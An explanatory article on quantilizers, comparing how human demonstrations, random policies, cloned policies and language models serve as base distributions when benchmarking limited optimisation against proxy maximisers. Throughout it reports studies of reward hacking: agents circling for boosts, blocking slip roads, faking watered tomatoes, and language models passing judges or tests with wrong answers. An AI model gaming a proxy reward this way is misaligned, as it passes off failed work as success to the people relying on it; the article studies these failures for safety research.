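# Choosing the base distribution when benchmarking quantilizers: human demonstrations, random policies, cloned policies and language models

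## What is a quantilizer, and what is its base distribution?

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that picks at random among good options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", a paper for AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. The design addresses a problem with scores that only roughly measure what people want: an agent can score highly without doing what they want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) opens with the well-known example of an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent got its highest score by travelling in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

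The game score in this case was the proxy reward, the score an agent has to optimise, which only approximates what the designer wants. The true reward measures what the designer wants, here a well-run race. The agent never sees the true reward, which experimenters use only for evaluation. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), proxy rewards are usually either written by hand or learned from human feedback, which can be noisy and inconsistent.

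A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task. An exploit is behaviour that earns high proxy reward but low true reward, such as the boat's circling. A proxy maximiser chooses whatever behaviour earns the highest proxy reward available, regardless of the consequences.

An agent can end up with an exploit just by picking actions by score, without long training. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot-control model proposes N candidate actions and the system takes the one with the highest predicted score. As N grows, the chosen action is more often one whose predicted score is too high.

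### Rank, cut, sample

The designer of a q-quantilizer supplies a proxy reward, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution (or base), which is a probability distribution over actions, trajectories or outputs. The agent ranks the items in the base by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together hold a fraction q of the base's probability. It then draws one of the kept items at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the base.

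The fraction is measured by probability, not by the number of actions. Suppose a boat race can be played in ten ways, each treated as one action, and the base distribution gives them unequal probabilities. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Course of play | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Probability under a 0.2-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (circles for boosts) | 2% | 100 | 0 | 10% |
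| B | 8% | 70 | 70 | 40% |
| C | 15% | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| D | 15% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| E | 15% | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| F | 15% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| G | 10% | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| H | 10% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| I | 5% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| J | 5% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With q = 0.2, the agent keeps 20 percentage points of probability. A and B together supply 10. C has 15, but the agent needs only 10 more, so it keeps two thirds of C. Dividing each kept amount by 0.2 makes the probabilities add up to one, which gives the last column.

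A quantilizer needs a rule for actions that tie at the cutoff. Carey, following Taylor, lets the designer order equal-scoring actions arbitrarily. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the remaining probability among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. The choice of rule matters when the proxy reward is coarse. If the proxy is pass or fail and 60% of the base distribution passes, the proportional rule produces the same agent for every q up to 0.6. An arbitrary order could favor a few of the passing actions for reasons unrelated to the task.

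Some versions fix a score instead of a fraction. Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed a quantilising agent of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They treat the reward threshold as a given parameter and leave open how an agent might set it for itself. For a known base distribution, the two versions are nearly equivalent, since each threshold leaves a definite fraction of the base above it.

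At q = 1 the agent simply imitates the base. As q falls towards 0, it settles on the highest-scoring behaviour in the base's support, the set of behaviours with more than zero probability under the base. In the table, any q of 0.02 or less makes the agent circle for boosts every time. Even then it is not quite a proxy maximiser. If the game also had a bug worth 1,000 points that no one in the base ever triggered, a proxy maximiser could find and use it, but a quantilizer could not at any q.

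### The 1/q bound

Taylor's case for the design rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. An action above the cut keeps all its probability and the rescaling multiplies it by 1/q, so Q(a) = D(a)/q. An action at the cut keeps at most all of its probability, so Q(a) is no more than D(a)/q, and an action below the cut has Q(a) = 0. For every action, therefore,

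Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

A 0.2-quantilizer never makes anything more than five times likelier than the base does. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base, and for a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The method is attractive because the designer does not have to know the hidden cost, and a designer who did know it could have written it into the reward.

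Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that keep costs low in this sense. A quantilizer gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap D(a)/q allows, then does the same for the next highest, until the probability runs out. This yields the most expected proxy reward possible under that cap.

The quantilizer's usual guarantee depends on the assumption that costs are never negative. If a behaviour is better than its proxy reward suggests, its hidden cost is negative. A base distribution can then have a low average cost only because hidden benefits offset hidden harms, and a quantilizer might discard the benefits and keep the harms. Carey works out which guarantees still hold when the assumption fails.

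### How much the bound depends on the base

In the table, the hidden cost is 100 for course A and zero for everything else. The base's expected cost is 2% of 100, or 2, and the quantilizer's is 10% of 100, or 10. This is five times the base's expected cost, the maximum the bound allows.

If the base circles for boosts 20% of the time instead of 2%, Course A alone fills the whole quota, and the 0.2-quantilizer circles in every race. The base's expected cost is now 20, so the bound on the quantilizer's expected cost is five times that, or 100. The bound still holds, but it is useless because 100 is the highest possible cost.

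An agent's exploit share is the fraction of its behaviour that consists of exploits. If c(a) is 1 for an exploit and 0 for anything else, the expected cost equals the exploit share, and the bound means that the quantilizer's exploit share is at most the base's exploit share divided by q. Once the base's share reaches q, this limit is 100% or more and rules nothing out.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a heap. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even though no one has inspected the apples. The comparison leaves out that a quantilizer first ranks the apples, then picks at random from the top of the ranking. If a fifth of the apples are rotten and the rotten ones look best, a 0.2-quantilizer picks a rotten apple every time.

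So the design's safety comes from the base distribution, not the proxy reward. MIRI gives the example of a system built to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. A quantilizer has some protection against choosing that plan, but only if the base distribution gives it very little probability.

The bound also says nothing directly about whether quantilizing is worth the trouble. True reward is proxy reward minus hidden cost when all are on one scale, and the selection gain is the true reward of the quantilizer minus the true reward of its own base. Putting the bound into that difference gives

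selection gain ≥ (rise in expected proxy reward) − (1/q − 1) × (base's expected hidden cost).

In the table, expected proxy reward rises from 45 under the base to 68 under the quantilizer, a gain of 23. Subtracting the penalty term, 4 × 2 = 8, leaves 15, which matches the rise in true reward from 43 to 58. At q = 0.02, the agent always circles and its true reward is 0, below the base's 43, but it still satisfies the 1/q bound. A smaller q raises the proxy reward but multiplies any hidden harm already present under the base.

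The effect of q also depends on what one draw from the base consists of. When the agent draws a whole trajectory, the factor 1/q applies to that trajectory. When it quantilizes each move separately, the factors multiply. With q = 0.1 at each of three moves, a particular sequence can become up to 1,000 times likelier than under the base. Two experiments that both use q = 0.1 may therefore allow very different departures from the base if one ranks single actions and the other ranks complete attempts. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

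### Four sources of a base

Taylor's paper does not settle where the base distribution should come from. MIRI suggests one possibility, weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, and warns that the method depends strongly on this choice. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where "trusted" distributions come from. Experimenters have four main candidates: human demonstrations, random policies, cloned policies and language models.

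Human demonstrations are recordings of people performing the task. They provide a finite set of trajectories to rank and resample but, as Carey points out, they do not give access to the distribution those trajectories came from.

A random policy is a program that chooses actions by chance, for example by giving every available action equal probability. The experimenter can draw as many trajectories as computing time allows and calculate the exact probability of each action.

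A behaviour-cloned policy is a model, usually a neural network, trained with supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. It can generate unlimited new samples and usually gives a probability for each action, though these probabilities may differ from the demonstrator's.

A pretrained language model is a large neural network trained to predict text, most of it written by people. It generates a continuation of whatever prompt it is given. Anyone who can run the model can draw many outputs and, with access to its internal scores, compute the probability of each one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes returning the best of several draws as a naive way to quantilize.

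### What a benchmark has to show

A quantilizer benchmark tests whether limited selection from a base distribution avoids the harm of maximising a flawed proxy reward while still improving on the base. The experimenter takes a task with a known true reward, hides that reward from the agents, and compares quantilizers at several values of q with an imitator and a proxy maximiser. Carey ran this kind of comparison on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations.

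The result depends on two differences in true reward. These are the selection gain and the gain over the maximiser, which is the quantilizer's true reward minus the proxy maximiser's. In the table's example, with a maximiser that circles for boosts, the selection gain is 15 and the gain over the maximiser is 58. However, the imitator also beats the maximiser by 43 points without using the proxy reward. Reporting only the gain over the maximiser would therefore attribute to quantilization a safety benefit that comes mostly from copying the base.

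*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimisation in this way would restrict an agent's planning across the board and significantly reduce performance, and that the added safety probably would not justify the loss. A benchmark can test this forecast by including tasks on which the proxy reward is accurate. The loss, like the protection, depends on which courses the base contains. If course A is removed from the table and its 2% is given to course J, the best remaining course is worth 70 and the 0.2-quantilizer averages 64, a loss of 6 points for unnecessary protection. If a maximiser could also discover an honest course worth 95 that the base never plays, the loss would be 31 points.

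## When does a quantilizer behave differently from a proxy maximiser?

Suppose a task contains an exploit that earns more proxy reward than any other behaviour. A proxy maximiser that finds the exploit uses it on every attempt. A quantilizer with the same proxy reward may use it never, sometimes or always, depending on how q compares with p, the total probability of exploits under the base distribution.

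### When exploits have the highest scores

The 1/q bound limits the quantilizer's exploit share to p/q. When exploits rank first, the share reaches that limit, because they enter the quota before anything else and only the remaining q − p goes to the best-scoring honest behaviour. If p is equal to q or larger, exploits fill the whole quota. One formula covers both cases:

exploit share = min(1, p/q).

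With p = 1%, the quantilizer exploits on 2% of attempts at q = 0.5, 10% at q = 0.1 and 50% at q = 0.02. At q = 0.01 or below, it exploits every time, and its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a maximiser that has found the same exploits. With p = 0, it never exploits, however small q is.

The share is smaller if some honest behaviour scores higher than every exploit. If the base gives that behaviour 5% probability, a 0.05-quantilizer always chooses it, even if p is 20%. Such a task is a poor test, though, because a maximiser choosing among the same behaviours would also choose the honest one.

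### When scores are tied

Many proxy rewards do not rank exploits above honest solutions. For example, software tests pass or fail a program, so a wrong program that passes gets the same score as a correct one. Let p now be the probability that the base distribution produces an exploit that passes, and g the probability that it produces an honest solution that passes, so the pass rate is p + g.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) puts the proportional rule for ties into a formula. Each tied item receives its base probability, divided by the base probability of the whole tied group, times the part of the quota that higher-scoring items have left over, divided by q. When q is below the pass rate, passes are the tied group and nothing scores higher, so the part left over is all of q. The two q's cancel:

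exploit share = p/(p + g).

With p = 1%, exploits make up 1.6% of all passes if honest passes are 60% of the base, and 50% if honest passes are only 1% of it. Lowering q further changes neither figure. If the proxy ranked the exploits first, a 0.01-quantilizer would exploit every time in both cases. A coarse proxy therefore protects the quantilizer much less when honest passes are rare than when they are common.

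This result may not hold under Taylor and Carey's arbitrary ordering of ties. At q = 0.01, p = 1% and g = 60%, such an ordering could put all the exploits first or last, so the exploit share could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The quantilising agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* has a similar property, because it treats all states above its reward threshold alike. Suppose k of the m states above the threshold δ show false rewards and have a true reward of zero. The average true reward over the m states is still at least δ(1 − k/m), whatever the false rewards are.

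Best-of-n sampling, a close relative of quantilizing, has the same ceiling when the score is pass or fail. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a system that draws N candidate answers, checks each one and submits a random one of those that pass. If the candidates for a task are independent, the chance of submitting a correct answer is, in the notation used here,

g/(p + g) × (1 − (1 − p − g)^N).

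The first factor does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. Sampling more candidates therefore makes the system more likely to have something to submit, but does not make a given submission more likely to be honest.

Across a set of tasks, lowering q can still do harm. Suppose p is 1% on every task, while g is 60% on the easy half and 1% on the hard half. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer exploits on 1.6% of easy attempts and 10% of hard ones, where most of the attempts it samples from are failures. At q = 0.02, the easy rate is unchanged but the hard rate is 50%. The overall exploit share rises from about 6% to about 26% and stays there for any smaller q.

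Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks where a language model generated programs until one passed the tests. Problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder and more prone to false passes, in which an incorrect program passes the tests. When the researchers penalised each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free.

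Two measurements of false passes seem to disagree about which models make a safer base distribution. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using stricter tests to decide which programs were wrong. That share rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong and found that it was higher for weaker models.

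A model can have a higher false-pass rate among its wrong programs but a lower exploit share, because the exploit share is the fraction of passing programs that are wrong. Using invented solve rates, suppose a weak model solves 20% of problems and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Then p, the fraction of all its programs that are wrong but pass, is 1.2%, and the exploit share is 5.7%. If a strong model solves 88% and 31% of its wrong programs pass, p is 3.7% but the exploit share is only 4.1%. The false-pass rate among wrong programs therefore cannot by itself predict what a quantilizer will do, since its exploit share also depends on how many correct programs pass.

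### Four bases on the same task

The source of the base distribution affects both p and the quality of the honest behaviour available. The following example separates these effects, using invented numbers. A task has four outcomes: an exploit with proxy reward 10 and true reward −10, a good result worth 8 on both measures, an ordinary result worth 5 on both, and a failure worth 0 on both. All four quantilizers use q = 0.1.

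| Base | Exploit | Good | Ordinary | Fail | True reward of base | Proxy reward of quantilizer | True reward of quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 4.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Random policy | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 98.98% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cloned policy | 1% | 6% | 68% | 25% | 3.78 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Language model | 5% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 3.2 | 9.0 | −1.0 |

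The labels stand for possible bases, not typical ones. Real demonstrations can contain exploits, and a real language model might never produce an exploit on a given task.

In the language-model row, exploits make up 5 of the quota's 10 percentage points and good results make up the other 5. The quantilizer therefore exploits half the time, and its true reward is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 8 = −1. This is the lowest true reward of the four, but the proxy reward is the highest, so an experimenter who chose a base by proxy reward would choose the worst one.

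A proxy maximiser that always exploits gets −10. All four quantilizers beat it, including the one that does worse than its own base. The comparison makes more sense after splitting the gain over the maximiser in two:

gain over the maximiser = selection gain + base advantage,

where the base advantage is the true reward of the base minus that of the maximiser.

| Base | Selection gain | Base advantage | Gain over the maximiser |
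|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 3.2 | 14.8 | 18.0 |
| Random policy | 0.45 | 10.05 | 10.5 |
| Cloned policy | 1.52 | 13.78 | 15.3 |
| Language model | −4.2 | 13.2 | 9.0 |

Most of each quantilizer's gain over the maximiser comes from its base distribution. The random policy has a large advantage over the maximiser because it nearly always fails, and failing carries no penalty here, while exploiting loses 10 points. Its quantilizer still fails on about 90% of attempts. The language model's quantilizer gets all of its advantage over the maximiser from the base, and selection then removes about a third of that advantage.

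The size of each gain depends on three quantities besides the exploit share. Let X be the true reward of an exploit, G the average true reward of the honest behaviour in the quantilizer's quota, and B the true reward of the base. If the maximiser always exploits, then

gain over the maximiser = (1 − exploit share) × (G − X).

The quantilizer beats its own base when

exploit share < (G − B)/(G − X).

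For the cloned policy, G is 7 and the limit is about 19%. Its quantilizer exploits on 10% of attempts, so it improves on the base. For the language model, G is 8 and the limit is about 27%, but its quantilizer exploits on 50% of attempts, so it does worse than the base. The limit is lower when exploits do more damage. If an exploit's true reward were −100 instead of −10, and the base's true reward were held fixed for simplicity, the language model's limit would fall to about 4%.

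These results are for a single q, and another choice could change the ranking. The language model's quantilizer has a true reward of 4.6 at q = 0.7, which is better than its base. Its true reward is 3.5 at q = 0.2, −1 at q = 0.1 and −10 at q = 0.05. As q falls from 0.2 to 0.05, its proxy reward rises only from 8.5 to 10. *Embedded Agency* warns that the risk level is a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

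The random policy needs a much smaller q. At about q = 0.01, its quota contains almost only ordinary results, and its quantilizer's true reward is 4.9, close to what the cloned policy achieves at q = 0.1. The random policy does poorly in the table because its quantilizer kept ten times as much of the base as was useful. The cloned policy does best at q = 0.07, with a true reward of 5.4. Finding any of these best values of q requires access to the hidden true reward.

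### The maximiser may not find the exploit

The −10 in this example assumes that the maximiser finds the exploit. If it finds only the good result, it gets 8. The human-based quantilizer then ties with the maximiser, and the other three score 7.5, 2.7 and 9 points lower. The quantilizers now appear useless or harmful, though their behaviour has not changed.

In experiments, the maximiser is usually a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely after it earns reward. Such a policy can learn an exploit only after producing it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket. Before training, the researchers multiplied how often the starting model produced each kind of worthless answer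 by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it began with the kind that had the highest product.

That product is the probability of an accepted exploit under the starting model, which is p in a pass/fail task. Only about one in 9,200 of the original model's responses fell into any of the worthless categories. Control runs without added examples showed no exploitation within 300 training steps, so the researchers added worthless answers to the model's earlier training data to study the effect.

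If the same model is both the quantilizer's base and the maximiser's starting point, p can be too low or too high for a benchmark. When p is tiny, both agents may avoid exploits during the test, and their true rewards then differ only in how well they do the task without exploiting. When p reaches q and exploits score highest, both agents exploit every time. The agents differ in safety between these extremes, when exploits are common enough for training to find them but rare compared with q.

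The rate of honest success also affects the trained maximiser. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. Their training method scores each answer against other answers to the same problem, and on a hard problem an accepted exploit is often the only answer that gets a reward. A pass/fail quantilizer is also most exposed to exploits on hard problems, because g is low there.

Training choices make the maximiser's result even less predictable. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 training runs on programming tasks and records the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were exploits. Models that exploited more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. Models with the same starting behaviour reached it at different times when the researchers changed the order of problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate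 (the size of each training update). The timing also varied between runs with identical settings. A benchmark that stops training early may therefore classify a maximiser as honest when further training would have made it an exploiter.

### Where the proxy reward goes wrong

Plotting proxy reward against hidden cost for the behaviours in the base shows whether quantilizing can help. In the favourable case, most behaviour has low proxy reward and low cost. A smaller group has high proxy reward and low cost, and an even smaller group has the highest proxy reward and a very high cost. A suitable q keeps much of the high-reward, low-cost group while giving the high-cost group little probability. If q is too large, the quantilizer mostly samples mediocre behaviour, as with the random policy in the example. If q is too small, it samples only from the high-cost group.

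In the unfavourable case, every behaviour with high proxy reward is harmful, so no honest high-reward behaviours dilute the exploits. A small q selects harmful behaviour, and a large q selects mediocre behaviour. The fault then lies mainly in the proxy reward, and a benchmark built on such a task provides little evidence about quantilizers in general.

A designer could avoid mediocre behaviour by keeping every behaviour in the base that scores within a fixed percentage of the best score, however rare it is. In the four-base example, a cutoff at 75% of the top score keeps only exploits and good results. This raises the exploit share of the random policy's quantilizer from 0.1% to 50%, because the random policy produces good results as rarely as exploits. The rule doesn't limit how much more likely an exploit can become relative to the base.

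*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calculates exactly how the location of a proxy's error matters, using five possible outputs, one base distribution and two proxy rewards. One proxy overrates two outputs that are rare under the base distribution, while the other makes its largest error on the most common output.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy that overrates rare outputs | Proxy that overrates a common output |
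|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base's true reward is 0.3085. Wahi applied two methods related to quantilizing to it, best-of-n sampling and regularised optimisation. Regularised optimisation maximises proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base.

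When the error was on rare outputs, best-of-n and regularised optimisation both improved at first. Best-of-n reached a true reward of about 0.680, then fell towards 0.100 because larger samples almost always contained output e. Regularised optimisation peaked at about 0.666 and fell to 0.398 at the weakest penalty tested. When the error was on the common output, both methods got worse from the start.

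A quantilizer applied to the same numbers behaves similarly. With the error on rare outputs, its true reward is 0.62 at q = 0.5 and peaks at 0.79 at q = 0.2, where it keeps outputs c, d and e. It then falls to 0.36 at q = 0.04 and to 0.10 at q = 0.005, where only e is left and the quantilizer matches the proxy maximiser. Its peak is higher than that of best-of-n because at q = 0.2 it never returns outputs a and b, while best-of-n still returns them sometimes.

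When the error is on the common output, the quantilizer improves on the base by at most about 0.001. Its true reward is 0.31 at q = 0.96, 0.22 at q = 0.66 and 0 at q = 0.5. Output a has probability 0.5 and the highest proxy reward, so the quantilizer always chooses it when q is 0.5 or lower, just as the maximiser does, even though q = 0.5 is only mild selection.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true reward can change as selection grows stronger in best-of-n and related methods: it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A quantilizer's true reward can fall and then rise if the proxy ranks a group of overrated behaviours just below the best honest behaviour. As q shrinks, the overrated group takes up more of the top q fraction, until q is small enough to exclude it. An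 experiment with only one value of q could fall on either side of the point where true reward changes direction.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, obtains a related result for regularised optimisation. The paper splits the proxy reward into true quality and a spurious feature, such as a style that raters like. How much regularised optimisation favours outputs of a given quality depends on how the spurious feature varies among outputs of that quality under the base distribution. Two bases can give different results with the same proxy reward, even if their outputs have the same distribution of true quality.

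## Does the base distribution decide what counts as over-optimisation?

In the four-base example, the language model's quantilizer at q = 0.2 exploits on a quarter of attempts and has a true reward of 3.5. That is above its own base's average of 3.2 but below the human demonstrations' average of 4.8. An experimenter could report the same agent as a success or as over-optimised, depending on which base it is compared with.

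*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking, a common name for this kind of over-optimisation, relative to a base policy. A proxy reward is acceptable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an acceptable proxy yields a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

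The correlation r weights each pair of situation and action by its share of the base policy's visits, with later visits counting for less. These shares make up the policy's occupancy measure. In a one-step task, the occupancy measure of the actions is the base distribution. Pairs that the base policy never visits have no weight, so a proxy can be wrong about them by any amount without lowering r.

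Under this definition, only one of the two proxies in Wahi's five-output example can lead to reward hacking. The proxy that overrates rare outputs has r = 0.93, so it is acceptable, and a quantilizer that optimises it too far is reward hacking. The proxy that overrates the most common output has r = −0.43, so it counts as a bad proxy, and optimising it is not reward hacking even though it lowers true reward from the start.

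### One agent, four verdicts

For a quantilizer with an acceptable proxy, reward hacking in this sense means a negative selection gain. The comparison changes if the experimenter judges the agent against a different base. The next table applies the definition to the invented numbers from the four-base example, with the language model's quantilizer at q = 0.2 as the agent.

| Base used for comparison | Correlation r | True reward to beat | Verdict on the agent (true reward 3.5) |
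|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 1.00 | 4.8 | Reward hacking |
| Random policy | 0.92 | 0.05 | No reward hacking |
| Cloned policy | 0.71 | 3.78 | Reward hacking |
| Language model | 0.29 | 3.2 | No reward hacking |

The proxy is acceptable for all four bases, though r varies widely. For the human demonstrations, r is 1 because they contain no exploits and the proxy is accurate about everything else. The random policy sets such a low threshold that an agent could exploit the proxy on 44% of attempts, produce good results on the rest, and still pass.

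More exploits in the base can also stop a failure from meeting the definition of reward hacking. If exploits made up 10% of the language model's outputs instead of 5%, with correspondingly fewer failures, r would be about −0.04. The proxy would then no longer be acceptable, so optimising it could not count as reward hacking.

Taken literally, the definition also includes agents that are simply incompetent. For example, the random policy's quantilizer at q = 0.1 exploits on only 0.1% of attempts, but its true reward of 0.5 is below that of the other three bases. When Laidlaw and colleagues classified their training runs, they counted a policy as hacking only if it also had a higher proxy reward than the base, which excludes this case.

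### What the correlation guarantees for a quantilizer

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward a policy gains over its base. Let σ be the standard deviation of a reward over the base's behaviour. For any policy that does only what the base sometimes does,

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the base. It equals the average of the ratio between the policy's probability for a behaviour and the base's, taken over the policy's behaviour, minus 1.

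The proof puts both rewards on a common scale and splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus an error. Under the base distribution, the error has variance 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy can raise its proxy reward by favouring behaviour with large positive errors, but it can gain at most √((1 − r²)χ²) this way. Any further rise in proxy reward has to come from higher true reward.

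A one-step quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything it keeps by 1/q, so its χ² is 1/q − 1, or slightly less if it keeps only part of the item at the cutoff. Laidlaw and colleagues do not work out this case. The calculations in the rest of this subsection apply their theorem but do not appear in their paper.

Suppose the proxy reward has a normal distribution under the base. At q = 0.1, the kept tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the base's mean. With χ² = 9, the penalty is 3√(1 − r²), so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if r is above about 0.81. Other values of q give these requirements:

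| q | Proxy gain in standard deviations | χ² | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 19 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 99 | 0.96 |

The requirement is lowest at q = 0.5, where it is about 0.60, so no choice of q comes with a guarantee if r is below that. At q = 0.9 the requirement is back at 0.81, because such mild selection hardly raises the proxy reward.

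The quantilizer will not necessarily do harm below these values, because the theorem covers every true reward with the given correlation, including those whose errors occur mostly among the highest-scoring behaviours. If proxy and true reward are jointly normal, the errors are spread evenly, and at q = 0.1 true reward rises by 1.755r standard deviations, which is an improvement for any positive r.

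The four-base example shows how cautious the guarantee can be. These are the results at q = 0.1:

| Base | r | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 1.00 | at least +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Random policy | 0.92 | at least +0.31 | +0.45 |
| Cloned policy | 0.71 | no worse than −1.5 | +1.52 |
| Language model | 0.29 | no worse than −10.2 | −4.2 |

The cloned policy's quantilizer improves on its base without any guarantee of improvement. In Wahi's example, the guarantee is much closer to the actual gain. With the proxy that overrates rare outputs and q = 0.04, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.042, and the actual gain is 0.054.

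Unlike the 1/q bound, the correlation theorem allows hidden benefits as well as hidden harms, but the designer needs to know r, which depends on the hidden true reward. The designer can estimate r by carefully evaluating a sample of the base's behaviour and comparing the results with the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues give a related result for proxies learned from data. If the learned reward's mean squared error over the base's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. In the normal case at q = 0.1, an error below about 19% of the variance would be enough. The designer has to measure the error on the base that the quantilizer will use, because a reward that is accurate on one base's outputs may be inaccurate on another's.

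A sample can also miss the exploits. The random policy in the example exploits once in 10,000 attempts, so a sample of 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of containing an exploit. A sample without one would suggest r = 1 instead of 0.92.

In tasks with many steps, the theorem concerns the situations an agent reaches, which can differ even when action probabilities are similar. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a car driving beside a cliff, where making a sharp turn slightly more likely barely changes the action probabilities but can put the car over the edge. They prove that no penalty based only on differences in action probabilities can guarantee an improvement on the base. A quantilizer that draws whole trajectories keeps the χ² divergence between the situations it visits and those the base visits at or below 1/q − 1. One that quantilizes each move separately has no such limit,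 because its departures from the base accumulate. The distinction disappears when a language model gives one response to a prompt, because that task has only one step.

### Five environments with one base each

Laidlaw and colleagues tested regularised optimisers, not quantilizers. They trained agents by reinforcement learning with a penalty for distance from the base policy, calculated from either action probabilities or occupancy measures.

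| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed of all cars | Short average commute | Clone of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving |
| Glucose | Low spending on insulin | Low health risk for a simulated diabetic patient | Clone of an automatic controller that the simulator's designers had tuned |
| Pandemic | Outcome of lockdown rules without their political cost | The same with political cost | Clone of a mix of hand-written and real government strategies |
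| Language model | Score from a reward model with 70 million parameters | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, after training on example responses |
| Tomato garden | Tomatoes that look watered to the agent | Tomatoes it has watered | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added |

The exploits are easy to recognise. In the traffic environment, a car stops on the slip road forever, so cars on the motorway never have to slow down for merging traffic. In the tomato garden, the agent stands on a sprinkler square from which every tomato looks watered.

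Three of the bases are clones, so they include any errors that cloning adds. Training the tomato base required the true reward, which a designer facing a real task would not have. None of the bases is a random policy or a set of recorded human attempts.

The next table gives median true rewards over five training runs. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. The two columns of best results show the reward at the most successful penalty strength for each type of penalty.

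| Environment | Base | No penalty | Best with action penalty | Best with occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.5 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the language-model environment, where the two types of penalty coincide, the best true reward was 16.94. The weakest penalties gave about 9, and the strongest, which held the model closest to its base, gave 16.1 to 16.3.

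Agents trained without a penalty fell far below the base policy in all four environments in the table. The researchers had tuned the training settings to produce this result so they could test whether a penalty would prevent hacking. In the traffic, glucose and pandemic environments, training also started from the base policy.

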